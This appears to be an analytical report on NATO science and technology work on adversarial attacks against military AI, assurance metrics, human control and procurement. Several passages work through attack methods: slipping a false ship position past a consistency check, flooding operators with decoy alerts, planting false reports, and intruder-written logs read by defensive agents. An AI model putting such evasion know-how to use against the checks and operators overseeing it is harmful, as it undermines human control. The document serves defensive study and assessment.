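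Even without an opponent, high accuracy on radar images can be misleading. A vehicle's radar image changes when the vehicle turns by a few degrees, so researchers often record it from all around. If they take one image per degree, train on the even-numbered angles and test on the odd ones, every test image is one degree away from two training images of the same tank on the same patch of ground. A classifier could score nearly 100% on this test and still fail on another tank of the same type with fuel drums on the back. A stricter test uses a different vehicle at a different site, much as the sonar research at the STO's maritime centre used a separate sea trial.

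### Counter-AI in a two-day course

The sensors committee also organised SET-336, the lecture series "Artificially Intelligent Military Situational Awareness". It covered "selected unclassified aspects" of counter-AI, which implies that it left out classified material. Slovakia's Armed Forces Academy hosted it on 12 and 13 June 2025. Wolfgang Koch of Fraunhofer FKIE and the University of Bonn directed it, and the other lecturers were Oliver Niggemann, Roy Streit, Stefano Coraluppi and Paolo Braca.

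Koch, Streit, Coraluppi and Braca are known for their work on tracking moving objects and combining data from several sensors. A tracking system can be harder to fool than a classifier that sees one image at a time, but only if it compares its sources. Many systems combine two measurements by giving the more precise one more weight:

combined position = (x₁ ÷ σ₁² + x₂ ÷ σ₂²) ÷ (1 ÷ σ₁² + 1 ÷ σ₂²)

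Here x₁ and x₂ are the measured positions and σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical errors.

Suppose a radar places a ship 10 kilometres away, with a typical error of 100 metres. The ship broadcasts its own position, which is normally accurate to 10 metres, but the crew falsely report 12 kilometres. The formula gives 11.98 kilometres, close to the false report, because it weights the broadcast by the accuracy of honest ships.

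Comparing the two measurements solves most of the problem. They should typically differ by about √(100² + 10²), or roughly 100 metres, and here they differ by 2,000. If the system rejects any difference over 300 metres, the crew can shift their reported position by 200 metres and usually pass a single check. But over 25 checks, the radar's random errors average out to about 20 metres, while the false shift stays at 200. An uncorrected fixed error in the radar would help the crew, because it wouldn't average out.

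The same reasoning applies when NATO forces try to mislead an opponent's software. A false broadcast alone is unlikely to work for long against a competent opponent. NATO forces would also have to fool the opponent's radar in a way that matched the broadcast, and keep the two consistent as the ship moved.

A practical reason for teaching so little of this openly is that a pattern that defeats an opponent's detector may stop working once the opponent learns about it and adds examples to the training data. Secrecy is therefore more valuable for counter-AI than for most defences, and open publications are a poor guide to how much counter-AI work NATO nations do.

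In a March 2026 foresight study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, examined how adversaries might counter AI-enabled capabilities. The study concluded that using AI in an attack does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, and that escalation will continue to depend on effects on the ground. However, AI's speed, opacity and reliance on physical infrastructure leave more room for error and misperception. Including infrastructure makes counter-AI much broader than adversarial machine learning, since an opponent can also disable a model by cutting the power to its data centre. The study is based on structured judgement about possible futures, not trials, so it is better at identifying dangers than at ranking them.

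### When the operator is the safeguard

HFM-330, a task group on meaningful human control of military AI, examined how to balance human decisions with increasingly autonomous systems and collected 17 candidate methods for assuring that people stay in control. The STO released its report on 14 January 2026, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The methods matter for assurance because supporters of a military AI system often answer doubts about its reliability by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Each method would need testing with real operators before it could support that answer.

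Flemisch (2025) calls transparency and meaningful human control "key" in *Human Factors and Human Systems Integration of Military Applications of Generative AI*, a set of slides probably from the Wachtberg meeting. He compares a person working with AI to a rider who can hold the reins tightly or let the horse do more by itself. One of his examples is software for operators who identify aircraft, which monitors how they use their displays and adjusts the displays to reduce errors and save time.

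Flemisch also uses a bow-tie diagram, a standard safety engineering tool that shows an accident in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with safeguards in between. For example, if the system misidentified an airliner in 10% of attacks and the operator independently missed 10% of those mistakes, 1% of attacks would lead to a wrong decision. The figure could reach 10% if the operator saw only the picture that deceived the software and that picture deceived people too. A second source of information, such as a radio call to the aircraft, may therefore add more safety than a second person at the same screen.

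An opponent can also overload the operator with false alerts. Suppose an officer needs one minute to check an alert and receives 40 an hour. If cheap decoys raise the number to 200, the officer can check only 60 of them, or 30%. Approving the rest unseen would make human control a formality, while ignoring them would let the opponent hide real targets among the decoys. A trial that shows an operator in full control when alerts are few is weak evidence of control under such an attack, so a fair trial would have to include someone playing the opponent.

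Testing each of the 17 methods in such trials, with and without an attack, takes 34 sets of trials, or 680 sessions with 20 operators in each set. Some of the 136 possible pairs of methods may also interfere with each other, for example if one method gives operators more information and the other tries to reduce their workload.

### What eight titles can show

The STO's list of 2025 publications includes eight from IST, none with adversarial machine learning in its title. This suggests that attacks were not a main subject of IST's publications that year, but it is weak evidence of what IST members were working on.

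Titles often don't show that a group's work covers adversarial machine learning. IST-163's report discussed attacks under a title about cyber defence, and a search for "adversarial" would have missed IST-169, whose title refers to robustness and accountability. Reports also appear years after the work begins. A task group that published in 2025 would typically have started in about 2021, and IST-221, which started in 2024, is unlikely to publish its report before 2027 or 2028.

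Eight is also a small number. The Turkish Ministry of National Defence lists 34 current and planned IST activities, and only the title of IST-221 refers to adversarial attacks. If publication titles mentioned them at the same rate, the chance that eight would all fail to do so is

(33 ÷ 34)⁸ = 0.79

In most years, one would therefore expect a list not to mention the subject, even while a task group was working on it full-time.

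NATO STO's *CPoW 2024* covers only the publicly releasable part of that year's research, so published lists probably undercount research on weaknesses in military systems more than research on topics such as radio standards.

Current activities are a better guide to priorities. Twelve of the 34 titles in the Turkish list refer to AI or machine learning, but only three (IST-215, IST-221 and IST-241) are about attacks on AI or its security. By this measure, interest in using AI has grown faster than interest in protecting it.

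### The groups now at work

The STO's whole programme had 343 activities at the start of 2024 and, according to Tampere Universities, has more than 450 in 2026. The table lists the activities most relevant to AI security and assurance. All except SAS-SCI-207 come from the Turkish list.

| Code | Subject | Type | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST-214 | AI adoption for defence interoperability | Task group | 2024–2027 |
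| IST-215 | AI assurance and security | Task group | 2024–2027 |
| IST-221 | Defence against adversarial attacks on machine learning | Task group | 2024–2027 |
| IST-234 | Exchanging machine learning models | Task group | 2025–2028 |
| SAS-SCI-207 | Assessing language technologies for military use | Task group | 2025–2028 |
| IST-235 | Explainable AI in defence and security | Task group | 2026–2029 |
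| Number not yet final | Agentic generative AI for cybersecurity in coalition networks | Task group | 2026–2029 |
| IST-241 | AI vulnerabilities in military applications | Specialists' meeting | 2026–2027 |
| IST-ET-131 | Monitoring and control of responsible AI development | Exploratory team | 2025–2026 |
| IST-ET-137 | Weighing risks and opportunities of military AI | Exploratory team | 2025–2026 |

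The Turkish Ministry of National Defence does not give mandates or name the participating nations. The public record therefore does not show basic facts about IST-221, such as whether its members test attacks on real military systems or mainly review published research.

Trifiletti describes two exploratory teams that began work in Paris in March, apparently of 2023, with backing from more than ten countries and NATO bodies. Eric Bloedorn and Diane Kotras of MITRE led the team on adopting AI, a likely forerunner of IST-214. Christina Liaghati and Keith Manville, also of MITRE, led the team on threats to AI-enabled systems in coalitions, which was almost certainly IST-ET-125 and probably led to IST-215.

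Liaghati and Manville's team planned to work closely with ATLAS, MITRE's public knowledge base of the methods attackers use against AI. The team wanted nations to share information about threats and weaknesses, improve their defences, and develop exercises in which a friendly team plays the attacker. Its longer-term aim was assurance. Liaghati gave the example of an officer who doesn't understand an AI tool and goes back to older methods, so even a secure system brings no benefit.

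MITRE's model for sharing is a US aviation programme that collects safety data from airlines and government, removes the names and returns the findings to everyone. According to Trifiletti, the programme has dramatically improved air safety, though MITRE published this account and it presents MITRE's work in a good light. The comparison is helpful but imperfect. Unlike a hazard such as bad weather, an opponent could use a list of weaknesses in military AI to learn which attacks work. Removing names also gives less protection in a small group. If only one ally operates a certain kind of drone, a report of a successful attack on that drone identifies the ally.

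The largest recent event on the subject was probably IST-210, a symposium on AI security and assurance for military systems, held in McLean, Virginia, in October 2025. The organisers invited selected authors to extend their papers for a special issue of the NATO S&T Journal, due in autumn 2026. *AISAMS26*, the journal's call for these papers, covers topics including adversarial AI, assurance metrics and the risks of frontier models. Prithviraj Dasgupta of the US Naval Research Laboratory is the lead guest editor, and the four other guest editors include Kotras, who now works at a consultancy.

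The journal's rules address two weaknesses of ordinary symposium papers: reviewers assess the extended versions, and the articles will be free for anyone to read. The extended versions must go well beyond the originals, for example with new experiments or robustness tests. However, the authors first had to clear their articles with their own national authorities, so an article on a weakness in a system now in use would be unlikely to be approved.

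The organisers of the Wachtberg meeting planned a follow-up, IST-238, in the same town for 24 to 26 March 2026. The Royal Military Academy's *NATO STO IST-238 Research Specialists' Meeting* says the event was meant to share experience of generative AI and help start new STO research, and that the slides would appear on the STO website afterwards.

Two planned activities could extend the work to newer systems. IST-241 is a specialists' meeting on finding and addressing AI vulnerabilities in military applications. The task group on agentic AI will study agents that defend a coalition's networks. Such an agent has to read logs and messages, some of which an intruder can write, and it needs permission to block connections or shut down computers. Some of those computers belong to other coalition members, which may not have agreed to let an ally's software shut them down.

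## Whether the findings reach acquisition programmes

IST-169 intended its robustness metrics partly for buyers, who could write a minimum score into a contract. STO research can reach acquisition programmes in several ways. A group can draft a NATO standard that ministries then quote in their tenders, or show a prototype to officers in an exercise. Its members can also advise buyers in their own countries. Research from other STO activities has reached a standard or a headquarters. There is little public evidence on whether the adversarial machine learning research has done the same, and some of the documents that could settle the question are closed to outsiders.

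### Who can read the results

Even the marking NATO UNCLASSIFIED restricts who can read a document, as NATO STO's *NATO Chief Scientist Report* on AI illustrates. The STO supplies these documents only to NATO, government agencies, genuine contractors and other recipients its national coordinators approve. According to NATO STO, anyone who wants to join a group also contacts the coordinators first, so the same official may influence both who does the research and who else reads it.

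| Marking | Harm from a leak | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | None expected | Anyone |
| NATO UNCLASSIFIED | No defined level | Officials, contractors and other approved recipients |
| NATO RESTRICTED | Detrimental to NATO's interests or effectiveness | People with a need to know |
| NATO CONFIDENTIAL | Damage to NATO | People with a need to know and a security clearance |
| NATO SECRET | Grave damage to NATO | People with a need to know and a higher clearance |

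A NATO security directive sets out these levels of harm and limits the number of posts whose holders may classify a document. Nations add their own conditions. Under the Czech military's rules in *ordering documents*, people and companies from outside the Czech Republic and certain other countries may not view NATO UNCLASSIFIED documents. Recipients may not pass the material on without the provider's knowledge, and an organisation that closes down must return it.

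The open share of the STO's output varies widely by subject. *Prírastkový zoznam dokumentov NATO STO*, from the national distribution centre for STO documents at Slovakia's Armed Forces Academy, lists the marking of each title. Of the first 45 titles, published between 2012 and 2014, 18 are open to everyone and 27 are limited. The human factors committee produced 13 of the 45, and 11 of those are open. The information systems and sensors committees produced 17, of which only 4 are open. A course on recognising targets by radar is among the limited titles. These figures predate most research on adversarial examples, but the information systems and sensors committees now do most of the STO's work on attacks against AI.

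IST-169's 2021 survey is easier to get, because any company or standards committee can read the Netherlands Aerospace Centre's version without a login.

### What is known about classified work on attacks

The STO holds classified research, but the public evidence that some of it concerns attacks on AI is indirect. The SET-336 lectures apparently left out classified aspects of counter-AI, though these could come from national programmes rather than an STO group. TNO suspects that the published research on attacks may be only a small part of the total, because confidentiality may keep some studies out of print, but it is referring to the whole field and does not mention NATO in this connection. Neither source identifies a classified STO report on the subject.

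A group that attacked a target recogniser in current service would have to protect any finding that showed an opponent how to defeat it. The threshold for NATO RESTRICTED is fairly low, and a working method for hiding vehicles from allied drones would easily meet it. It is therefore reasonable to expect open reports to contain mostly general methods and public data, while results on real equipment stay closed. IST-169's open papers fit this pattern, but they would look the same if the group had never tested real equipment.

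### How a standard gets into a tender

SET-269, a research group under the sensors committee, drafted a STANREC (a NATO standardization recommendation) on infrared signature requirements for buying new warships. A ship's infrared signature is the heat radiation that lets a missile or camera detect it. Navies can choose whether to follow the STANREC for each class of ship, but the people who specify ships can use it directly, which they usually can't do with a technical report.

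NATO has long set limits of this kind. *Countersurveillance Requirements for Future Main Battle Tanks Infrared/Thermal Aspects* (STANAG 4319, 1991) was a standardization agreement that limited the infrared signature of all future main battle tanks. It is now inactive. Its text was restricted, but a public catalogue lists its number, title and purpose. A restricted standard on AI robustness might also be listed publicly, so restricting its text would not necessarily hide its existence.

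The last step, from standard to tender, is routine paperwork. The Estonian Centre for Defence Investments' *NATO Standardization Document Access Guide for non-Estonian citizens* (2026) explains this step for foreign bidders. The technical specification in a tender lists the NATO standards and notes whether each is public or classified. Bidders must check that the standards are still valid. A research group's conclusions can therefore bind suppliers through a standard, even if those suppliers don't know about the group.

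Signatures suit this treatment because they are physical quantities. If one ignores the air between them, a heat-seeking missile can detect a ship at a range of

R = √(I ÷ E)

where I is the strength of the radiation that the ship sends towards the missile and E is the weakest radiation that the missile can detect. Suppose I is 1,000 watts per steradian (a unit of solid angle) and E is 0.00001 watts per square metre. The range is then 10,000 metres. A navy that wants to halve it needs a ship that radiates a quarter as much, or 250 watts per steradian. It can write that number into the contract and measure it at sea.

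The ship's signature is still 250 even if an opponent later builds a missile that can detect it from further away. A robustness score is less stable, because a stronger attack can make it fall sharply without any change to the model, as Croce and Hein found. A STANREC on robustness would therefore have to name the attacks and the version of the software that runs them. It would also need a date for reviewing the list, because opponents will use newer attacks.

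The STO's maritime research centre has worked on standards more directly. At a Portuguese naval exercise in 2023, it tested software that assigns tasks to unmanned vessels from different nations, and more than 100 nodes from 30 institutions exchanged messages through the centre's systems. According to the STO's highlights for that year, the test helped to develop the software and introduce it into STANAG 4817. The centre also worked on how forces could use STANAG 4748, NATO's standard for underwater digital communication.

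Nations have a strong reason to adopt such standards, since their vessels cannot work together without a common format. This reason does not apply to robustness tests, because the Netherlands can protect its own target recogniser even if Norway uses a different test, or none. Allies have more reason to agree on a common test when they exchange models, the subject of task group IST-234, because the receiving nation has to judge a model it did not train.

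AVT-315, a group on landing helicopters on ships, is a useful precedent for building a common test. Research results had been hard to compare because each nation has its own ships and helicopters, so the group designed a generic destroyer and helicopter for everyone to simulate. According to NATO STO, several nations are now starting to use simulation to support the trials that decide when a helicopter may land. Researchers could similarly build a generic target recogniser, trained on data that everyone may see. Nations could then compare attacks and metrics without exposing the weaknesses of the models they actually use.

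### A prototype in a headquarters

IST-192 instead took its research to users by testing ANTICIPE in the exercise STEADFAST JUPITER 2023. ANTICIPE is software that extracts critical information from large volumes of incoming data and supports decisions with a war-gaming tool. An earlier group, IST-157, had worked on the software, but the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine kept ANTICIPE out of previous exercises. In STEADFAST JUPITER 2023, nearly 7,000 people worked through a simulated war. The exercise had 24 training audiences, mainly military headquarters, and its main phase lasted ten days from 10 October, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST JUPITER 2023 Concludes* (2023).

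Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops future military capabilities, sponsored the experiment through its innovation branch. The command's fact sheet, *Human Considerations in Artificial Intelligence for Command and Control* (2023), lists informing work already in progress on concepts and capabilities for decision-making as one purpose, so the results had readers who could turn them into requirements.

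ANTICIPE passed the accreditation process for an exercise classified NATO Secret, and a "shadow" headquarters used it throughout. NATO STO says the experiment raised the system from technology readiness level 4, where a technology works in the laboratory, to level 6, where a prototype works in realistic conditions. At level 9, the finished system has been proven in operations. NATO STO admits that live performance was "not perfect" but calls the project a clear success, partly because visiting generals and admirals showed interest in it.

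Development then continued, with further tests expected. NATO STO reports no purchase and still calls ANTICIPE a prototype in its highlights for 2024. Advancing two readiness levels in one exercise is a real achievement, but a programme manager usually wants technology much closer to level 9. NATO STO uses the common phrase "valley of death" for this gap between research and adoption when discussing a project on directed energy weapons.

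IST-192 also shows that a successful trial may reveal little about resistance to attack. The group studied trust, situation awareness, workload, and the software's effect on a headquarters' organisation and routine. Its published objectives do not include deliberate deception, although a tool that picks out critical information from incoming reports is an obvious target for false ones. Accreditation covered whether the software could run safely on a secret network, but not whether a planted report could mislead it. An exercise could easily test this by having a few officers plant false reports.

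NATO STO lists publications and data sets as ways in which others exploit the results of an Arctic ocean research programme. It also credits a meeting of 39 people on Arctic sensors with improving the basis for future procurement, without naming any purchase. Such statements about impact may be true, but they describe only an opportunity to influence purchases.

### NATO's strategy, its review board and its buying agency

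NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021, about two weeks after IST-169 presented its survey. The survey is therefore unlikely to have shaped the text, though members of the group could have commented on earlier drafts. One of the strategy's six principles of responsible use, reliability, commits the allies to testing the safety, security and robustness of AI applications throughout their life. It does not specify how to test them, so metrics like IST-169's could be useful.

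STO research reached NATO's 2021 strategy in at least one case. According to the STO, the strategy mentions ANTICIPE as an example of AI-assisted decision-making. That was two years before the exercise, so policymakers evidently knew of the system before anyone had tested it under realistic conditions. NATO has published only a summary of the strategy, which makes it hard to tell what other research the drafters used.

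In 2022 NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice. Its first task was a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 also called for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI. A certification standard could spread research findings more widely than any single contract, because it would apply to many purchases. It is unclear whether the board has used STO metrics. A standard that only required robustness would be weak evidence that it had, because the board could write that requirement using the ISO definition alone. A formula for accuracy under attack that specified a norm, a perturbation budget and a list of attacks would be much stronger evidence.

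Member nations buy most military equipment themselves. NATO also buys systems for common use, and its Communications and Information Agency handles much of the software. In March 2025 the agency bought Maven Smart System, a commercial product from the US company Palantir that uses AI to support intelligence work, targeting and planning. The purchase came about six months after the requirement was defined.

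An STO task group may spend three years on research alone, so it cannot respond in time to a fast purchase. It can help only if a usable test already exists when the agency starts writing its requirements. Evidence of that help would be in the statement of work and the acceptance tests, which bidders see but the public generally does not. Buying a finished product also limits what the agency can test, because the seller may refuse the access needed for a proper evaluation.

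### What researchers take home

National laboratories are probably the most important route into acquisition, and the hardest to observe. Several of IST-169's authors work for laboratories that do research for their countries' defence ministries or armed forces. A scientist who has spent three years comparing metrics can tell a colleague in a procurement team which ones to distrust. That advice may change a requirement even if no document mentions NATO.

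Such advice may be most valuable when it stops a purchase. For example, a ministry might reject a missile detector because the supplier will not explain how it trained the model. IST-169's mandate was largely about this kind of product. A search limited to signed contracts would miss such rejections.

The only recorded transfer to a national laboratory is the Netherlands Aerospace Centre's version of the survey, in which de Marchi and colleagues call accountability "likely a future requirement" for military systems. They are predicting what ministries will ask for, and the report is not evidence that the Dutch ministry has asked for accountability.

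Another Dutch laboratory, TNO, seems to have relied largely on sources outside the STO. *Adversarial AI in the cyber domain* (Brink, Kamphuis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed attacks for TNO's cyber and electronic warfare researchers. It accompanied an international summit on responsible military AI that the Dutch government organised in February 2023, sixteen months after the IST-169 survey. Its 22 references include a draft from NIST and a research agenda from the Dutch defence ministry, but no STO publications. They also include a review by Biggio and Roli, published in a scientific journal. Roli co-wrote the IST-169 paper on demonstrators later in 2023, so TNO did know some of his work, though not through the STO.

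The missing citation is suggestive but weak evidence. Brink and colleagues counted more than 2,400 publications on adversarial AI in the cyber domain for 2021 alone. If they had picked 22 of those at random, the chance of including any particular one would have been below 1%. A Dutch defence laboratory is more likely than most readers, though, to know a prize-winning Dutch paper from a NATO symposium. But Brink and colleagues were writing about cyber security, and IST-169's survey relied mainly on research with images.

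### Tracing the metrics through standards and guidance

IST-169's metrics would be easiest to recognise in a technical standard. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. The first part, an overview of existing methods (ISO/IEC, 2021), came out in March 2021, seven months before the NATO symposium, so the survey could not have been a source for it. The second part, on formal methods, followed in 2023, and a third, on statistical methods, is a draft international standard.

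The draft's statistical methods are the closest match to what IST-169 studied. The draft lists three earlier ISO/IEC documents, and no NATO ones, as the references needed to apply it. The absence of NATO documents is not very informative, because standards committees normally list other standards there and put research papers in a separate bibliography. The only documented influence is that of ISO/IEC on IST-169, which took its definition of robustness from an ISO/IEC draft.

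The best comparison for guidance on buying is the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). The agency helps the defence ministries of EU countries, most of which are also in NATO, to work together. The white paper includes a proposed acquisition process with a risk assessment, and its chapter on impacts has a section on deceiving models. Seven of the sixteen authors work for the defence companies Airbus, Thales, MBDA and Indra, and three for the Italian and Romanian defence ministries. A contributor came from TNO. The agency sent the draft to the EU ministries for approval in December 2024 and published it in May 2025 as "food for thought" rather than rules.

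A chapter on standards and regulation describes ten relevant activities, none of them NATO activities. They include work by NIST, the OECD, the EU's aviation safety agency and two European defence research projects.

The white paper's annex lists properties that a trustworthy system should have and, for many of them, gives a source and a way to measure them. The European Defence Agency cites NATO's principles of responsible use as the source for one property, governability, which covers people's ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. NATO policy has therefore reached European guidance on AI, with attribution. The robustness entry does not credit STO research in the same way. It shares a definition with IST-169, but both definitions come from ISO, so the match is not evidence that the entry drew on STO work. A reference to an STO paper elsewhere in the white paper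 would show that its writers had read the research, but not that buyers would use the metrics.

The annex also overlaps with the other half of IST-169's mandate. Under traceability, the agency wants developers to track data and events throughout a system's life, and it suggests logging as one way to do so. This is close to what IST-169 called accountability, but the agency's source is the EU's ethics guidelines, by way of a European research project. Keeping records is a sensible requirement that two organisations can easily arrive at independently.

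IST-169's work could fill a gap in the robustness entry, whose advice on measurement is to "Measure delays, errors, deviations, introduce errors and simulate attacks." The entry doesn't specify a norm, a perturbation budget or which attacks to use, so a supplier could comply by running one weak attack. A contract needs a more specific requirement, such as that the model must label at least 80% of 500 test images correctly under every listed attack, with no pixel changing by more than a stated amount, and that the buyer must repeat the test after each update. The attacker in the test should also know the defences, which Brink and colleagues call the "transparent box" case, one step beyond a white-box attack.

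Even with that clause, the result depends partly on chance. If the 500 images are a random sample, a model whose true accuracy under these attacks is 77% has about a 6% chance of passing. A model with a true accuracy of 83% has about a 97% chance, and one at 80% passes roughly half the time. A buyer who needs a true accuracy of 80% should set the pass mark a few points higher or use more images. The supplier will want a lower mark, and the two sides have to settle this before the test.

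The annex's entry on testability would also help the buyer's testers a great deal. In it, the agency states that testers should be able to control a model's configuration as well as its inputs. If ministries insisted on this in contracts, suppliers could no longer use a closed interface to hide a model's weaknesses. The annex is less helpful on "AI self-protection", a system's ability to resist reverse engineering and misuse, because the agency gives no way to measure it.

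National assurance rules are the remaining place to look. The British defence ministry has its own rules for dependable AI, and Dstl had a researcher in IST-169. If the metrics influenced those rules, the wording should show it. A general demand that systems withstand attack could have come from many sources, but far fewer would explain a requirement to report adversarial frequency and severity at a stated budget.

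### Reports on a shelf, or advice behind closed doors

On one reading, the groups mainly produce reports. Their formal task ends with publication, after which the members return to other work and nobody is responsible for turning a metric into a requirement. IST-169's survey has been free to read since 2021, so if a standards committee or the European Defence Agency overlooked it, secrecy cannot be the reason. ANTICIPE remained a prototype despite having a powerful sponsor and an audience of generals. Because the survey makes a mistake about adversarial severity, it may be better if buyers have not copied its metrics.

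On the other reading, the groups influence acquisition through the people who write the reports, and the reports themselves are a by-product. Governments pay for their researchers' time in these groups year after year, presumably because they get something back. Much of what they get would be out of public view, such as a warning to a colleague, a restricted annex to a contract, or a test that a laboratory runs on a supplier's model and never publishes. STO research can get into documents written for buyers, as it did with SET-269. Its AI research could have a comparable effect without leading to a public standard.

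A lack of public evidence does little to show whether the groups mainly produce reports or influence purchases behind closed doors. Suppose a thorough search of open documents would find the metrics in a purchase 2% of the time in the first case and 15% of the time in the second. Someone who began undecided and found nothing would lower the probability of hidden influence only from 50% to 46%, while a single clear find would raise it to 88%. The percentages are guesses, but with any plausible ones a find would be much more informative than a failed search, so it makes sense to look for evidence that fits one explanation much better than the other.

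The survey's reversed explanation of adversarial severity could help trace the survey's influence on acquisition programmes. If a requirements document repeated that explanation, it would almost certainly have come from the survey, directly or through another source.

Comparing nations would also help. If influence passes through people, the countries whose researchers wrote IST-169's survey should have started requiring attack tests earlier than similar allies that sent nobody to the group. Countries with large AI programmes are more likely both to join such a group and to write rules early, so Sweden and the Netherlands would be more informative than the United States.

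Interviews could reveal influence that documents do not record. An interviewer could ask former members to name a purchase that their advice changed, then ask the officials responsible to confirm or deny it without seeing the members' answers. Interviewing only the members would overstate the group's influence. If officials who had bought machine learning systems in the authors' countries had never heard of the group, and their acceptance tests contained no deliberate attacks, the case for hidden influence would be very weak.

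The STO could supply some evidence at little risk. National distribution centres could count how many requests for a limited report come from procurement offices, and publish the totals without revealing the report's contents or the readers' names. If forty procurement officers had requested a report, it would be hard to argue that procurement staff had ignored it, although a report with no such requests might still have influenced a purchase through its authors.
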